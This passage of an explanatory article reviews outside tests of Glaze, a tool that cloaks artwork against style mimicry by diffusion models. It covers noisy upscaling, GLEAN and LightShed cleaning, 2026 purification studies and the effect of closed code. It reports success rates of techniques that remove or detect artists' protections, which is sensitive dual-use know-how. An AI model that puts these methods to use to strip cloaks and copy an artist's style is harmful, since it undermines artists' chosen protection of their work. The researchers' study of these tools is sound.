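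Hönig and colleagues think the fine-tuning probably explains the gap. They used a standard public script, while the Glaze team's script, which they had also obtained, produced worse forgeries even from unprotected art. They suspect this was because it ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1. Any protection looks stronger when the forgery method is weak, and the researchers would have had trouble discovering that weakness without the Glaze team's script.

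They then tried four kinds of robust mimicry, which is mimicry that succeeds even when the attacker has only protected images. The best, noisy upscaling, had a median success rate above 40% against every tool. It worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answers the main objection to IMPRESS. A strengthened version of IMPRESS, the only one of the four that requires access to the image model's internals, had no clear advantage.

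The researchers also counted the best of the four results for each prompt, which raised the average for Glaze to 56.6% on quality and 51.2% on style. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the best of four attempts would score above 50% against a single attempt from unprotected art even if all the methods were equally good. But a real forger can also choose the best of four, so the advantage is realistic.

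The study has other limits. Each artist's score rests on fifty judgments, so it has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Scores also varied widely between artists. With noisy upscaling, mimicry from Glaze-protected work scored 12% on quality for one contemporary artist and 56% for Edward Hopper. Most of the annotators were probably not artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Comparing two forgeries also doesn't show whether either would fool a buyer, and the researchers found cases in which the model imitated the artist badly even from unprotected work.

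### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had ended, so the researchers tested it on a single artist, Stas Voloshin, whose cartoon-style work they had permission to show. The Glaze team had advertised better protection for smooth art such as cartoons. Hönig and colleagues again had only the Windows program, with what they call "unknown parameters", and used its highest setting. The new cloaks were more visible, but they judged that noisy upscaling still gave almost perfect mimicry. One artist is too few to give a success rate for version 2.0, but the test was a fair check on the Glaze team's claim about smooth art.

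In its reply, the Glaze Project confirmed that the attack had a significant impact on version 1 and said it had "some impact" on version 2.0. It objected mainly that noisy upscaling removes the artist's own detail along with the cloak. The damage is worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures, while smooth, flat styles are more vulnerable to the attack. The team had found the reverse with IMPRESS, which worked least well on smooth surfaces. The safest kind of art therefore depends on the attack, and an artist can't know in advance which one a mimic will use.

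The Glaze team released version 2.1 with what it called "short term tweaks" and said it was planning a stronger update. It published sample pictures to show how 2.1 held up. Hönig and colleagues accepted that 2.1 protects against the attacks they had described, but pointed out that attackers could adapt again. Neither side backed its view of 2.1 with a user study like the one on version 1.1.1.

### Attacks trained on the program's output

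Other researchers have used Glaze to make training data for an attack. In *GLEAN*, Kim and Woo (2024) cloaked 120,000 AI-generated pictures with several versions of Glaze, including 2.1, and trained a small model on most of them to predict the cloak from the cloaked picture. Subtracting the predicted cloak gives a cleaned picture. Twenty volunteers then chose between forgeries made from original, cloaked and cleaned art. For Rembrandt, they chose the forgery made from original art 41% of the time, the one from cleaned art 43% of the time and the one from cloaked art 16% of the time. All three artists in the test were historical, so the earlier objection that models already know the styles being tested applies here too.

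The way the team distributes Glaze did hinder the attackers. The program runs only on Windows and Mac and has no command-line version, so Kim and Woo couldn't process pictures automatically on a large cluster of computers. They wanted to train on human-made art, but estimated that cloaking a large enough set would take four to seven months on one graphics card. They asked the Glaze team for a cloud version or a ready-made set of cloaked pictures, and got no answer. They decided not to publish their own code until they heard back.

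Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) took the same approach further in *LightShed*. They write that they exploited the "wide availability" of the protection tools to generate training examples, which only required running the programs. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. These figures don't show how well a model can learn from a picture after LightShed has cleaned it, but detection is enough for a company that only wants to keep poisoned pictures out of its training data.

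The LightShed researchers share their code only on request and only for research. Like Kim and Woo, they restricted a tool that a mimic could use immediately, while arguing publicly that the protections are weak. The Glaze team has posted replies to IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, but apparently not to LightShed.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, used LightShed to study the changes that Glaze and Nightshade make to pictures. They ran nine pictures through the tools at the default settings and found that the changes had a regular structure that closely followed the content of each picture. Applying Nightshade and then Glaze made the changes easier to detect, which matters to artists because the tools' developers recommend using both. Nine pictures are only enough to suggest a problem, but the researchers found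 it using the released programs, without the source code.

### Tests from 2026

More recent tests have mostly left Glaze out. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, showed that general-purpose image models can remove many kinds of protection when a user asks for a cleaner picture. In one test on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, CLIP ranked Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the forgeries made from the protected pictures, and for 74.6% of those made after a general-purpose model had cleaned the pictures. More capable models generally did better. The researchers tested Mist and not Glaze for style protection, and they say they gave priority to methods with public code, data and trained models.

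The style tests in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) covered Mist and PhotoGuard, another protection method, but not Glaze. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on a benchmark of 300 artworks, also without Glaze. Noisy upscaling still removed most of the protection two years after the Zurich study. Even at the strongest setting, the best single method kept only about half of the artworks above a modest threshold. At that threshold, raters judged that about half of the forgeries had lost the style or were too distorted to use. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. If Glaze follows the same pattern, an individual artist can learn little from an average success rate.

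### Whether secrecy slowed attackers

The Zurich study allows a direct comparison between a closed tool and two open ones. These are the average success rates across the ten artists, where a higher figure means weaker protection:

| Tool | Code | No countermeasure (quality / style) | Noisy upscaling (quality / style) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze 1.1.1 | Closed | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% |
| Mist | Public | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% |
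| Anti-DreamBooth | Public | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% |

Glaze held up two to six percentage points better than the two open tools under attack, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance with ten artists. It did worse than both when no attack was applied. Any advantage secrecy gave Glaze against noisy upscaling was small.

The comparison doesn't show how Glaze would fare against someone who had read its code and designed an attack around it, because noisy upscaling doesn't use any tool's code. The researchers attacked all three tools in the same study, so their results also don't show whether secrecy delayed attacks on Glaze. The tools also work differently. Glaze and Mist interfere with the part of the model that turns a picture into features, while Anti-DreamBooth interferes with the part that removes noise.

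Tests by Pleimling and colleagues suggest that attackers gain more from better image models than from studying one tool. Training one of their general models on pairs of original and protected pictures from UnGANable, a tool that protects photos of faces, raised its success rate from 63.7% to 69.7%, but a newer general model reached 77.8% with no such training. LightShed, which was trained specifically on Mist, also removed Mist's changes poorly in their tests. This evidence is indirect, because pairs of pictures reveal less than source code does.

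The best evidence that keeping the code closed hinders attacks is the trouble Kim and Woo had without a command-line version, which they could have written themselves if the code had been open. Closed distribution slowed their attack, but it didn't stop them from training on 100,000 pictures.

### What testers could and couldn't measure

Without the code, outsiders have compared artists, tested successive versions, shown that cloaks became more visible in 2.0, and detected and analysed the changes. Anyone with the program and enough computing time could extend the Zurich study to Glaze 2.2.

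Kang and colleagues compared their six methods at nine fixed strengths, each defined by the most that any pixel may change. Glaze's sliders don't let a tester set such a limit, so a tester can measure how much a finished picture has changed but can't hold Glaze and another tool to the same limit beforehand.

Without the code, a tester can't easily find out why a protection fails. When noisy upscaling defeated Glaze 2.0, the cause could have been the whole approach, too low a limit on how much the cloak could change the image, or too short a search for an effective cloak. A researcher with the code could raise the limit or lengthen the search and see whether the protection recovered.

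Some tests require the code. To test whether developers could design protections that survive cleaning by a general image model, Pleimling and colleagues built the cleaning step into the process that creates the protections. They did this for UnGANable and one other open tool, but the protections still mostly failed. They couldn't try it on a watermarking tool whose training code wasn't public, and the same obstacle applies to Glaze. An attack that depends on how Glaze 2.2 chooses its target style is equally hard to test, because the only published rule for that choice dates from 2023.

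Closed code may also lead researchers to choose other tools. Artists know Glaze much better than most of the methods in the 2026 studies, but it is slow and someone has to operate it by hand, which makes it unappealing for a large experiment. A command-line version would remove much of that difficulty without releasing the source code. The most detailed outside figures for Glaze, the Zurich ratings, are still for version 1.1.1.
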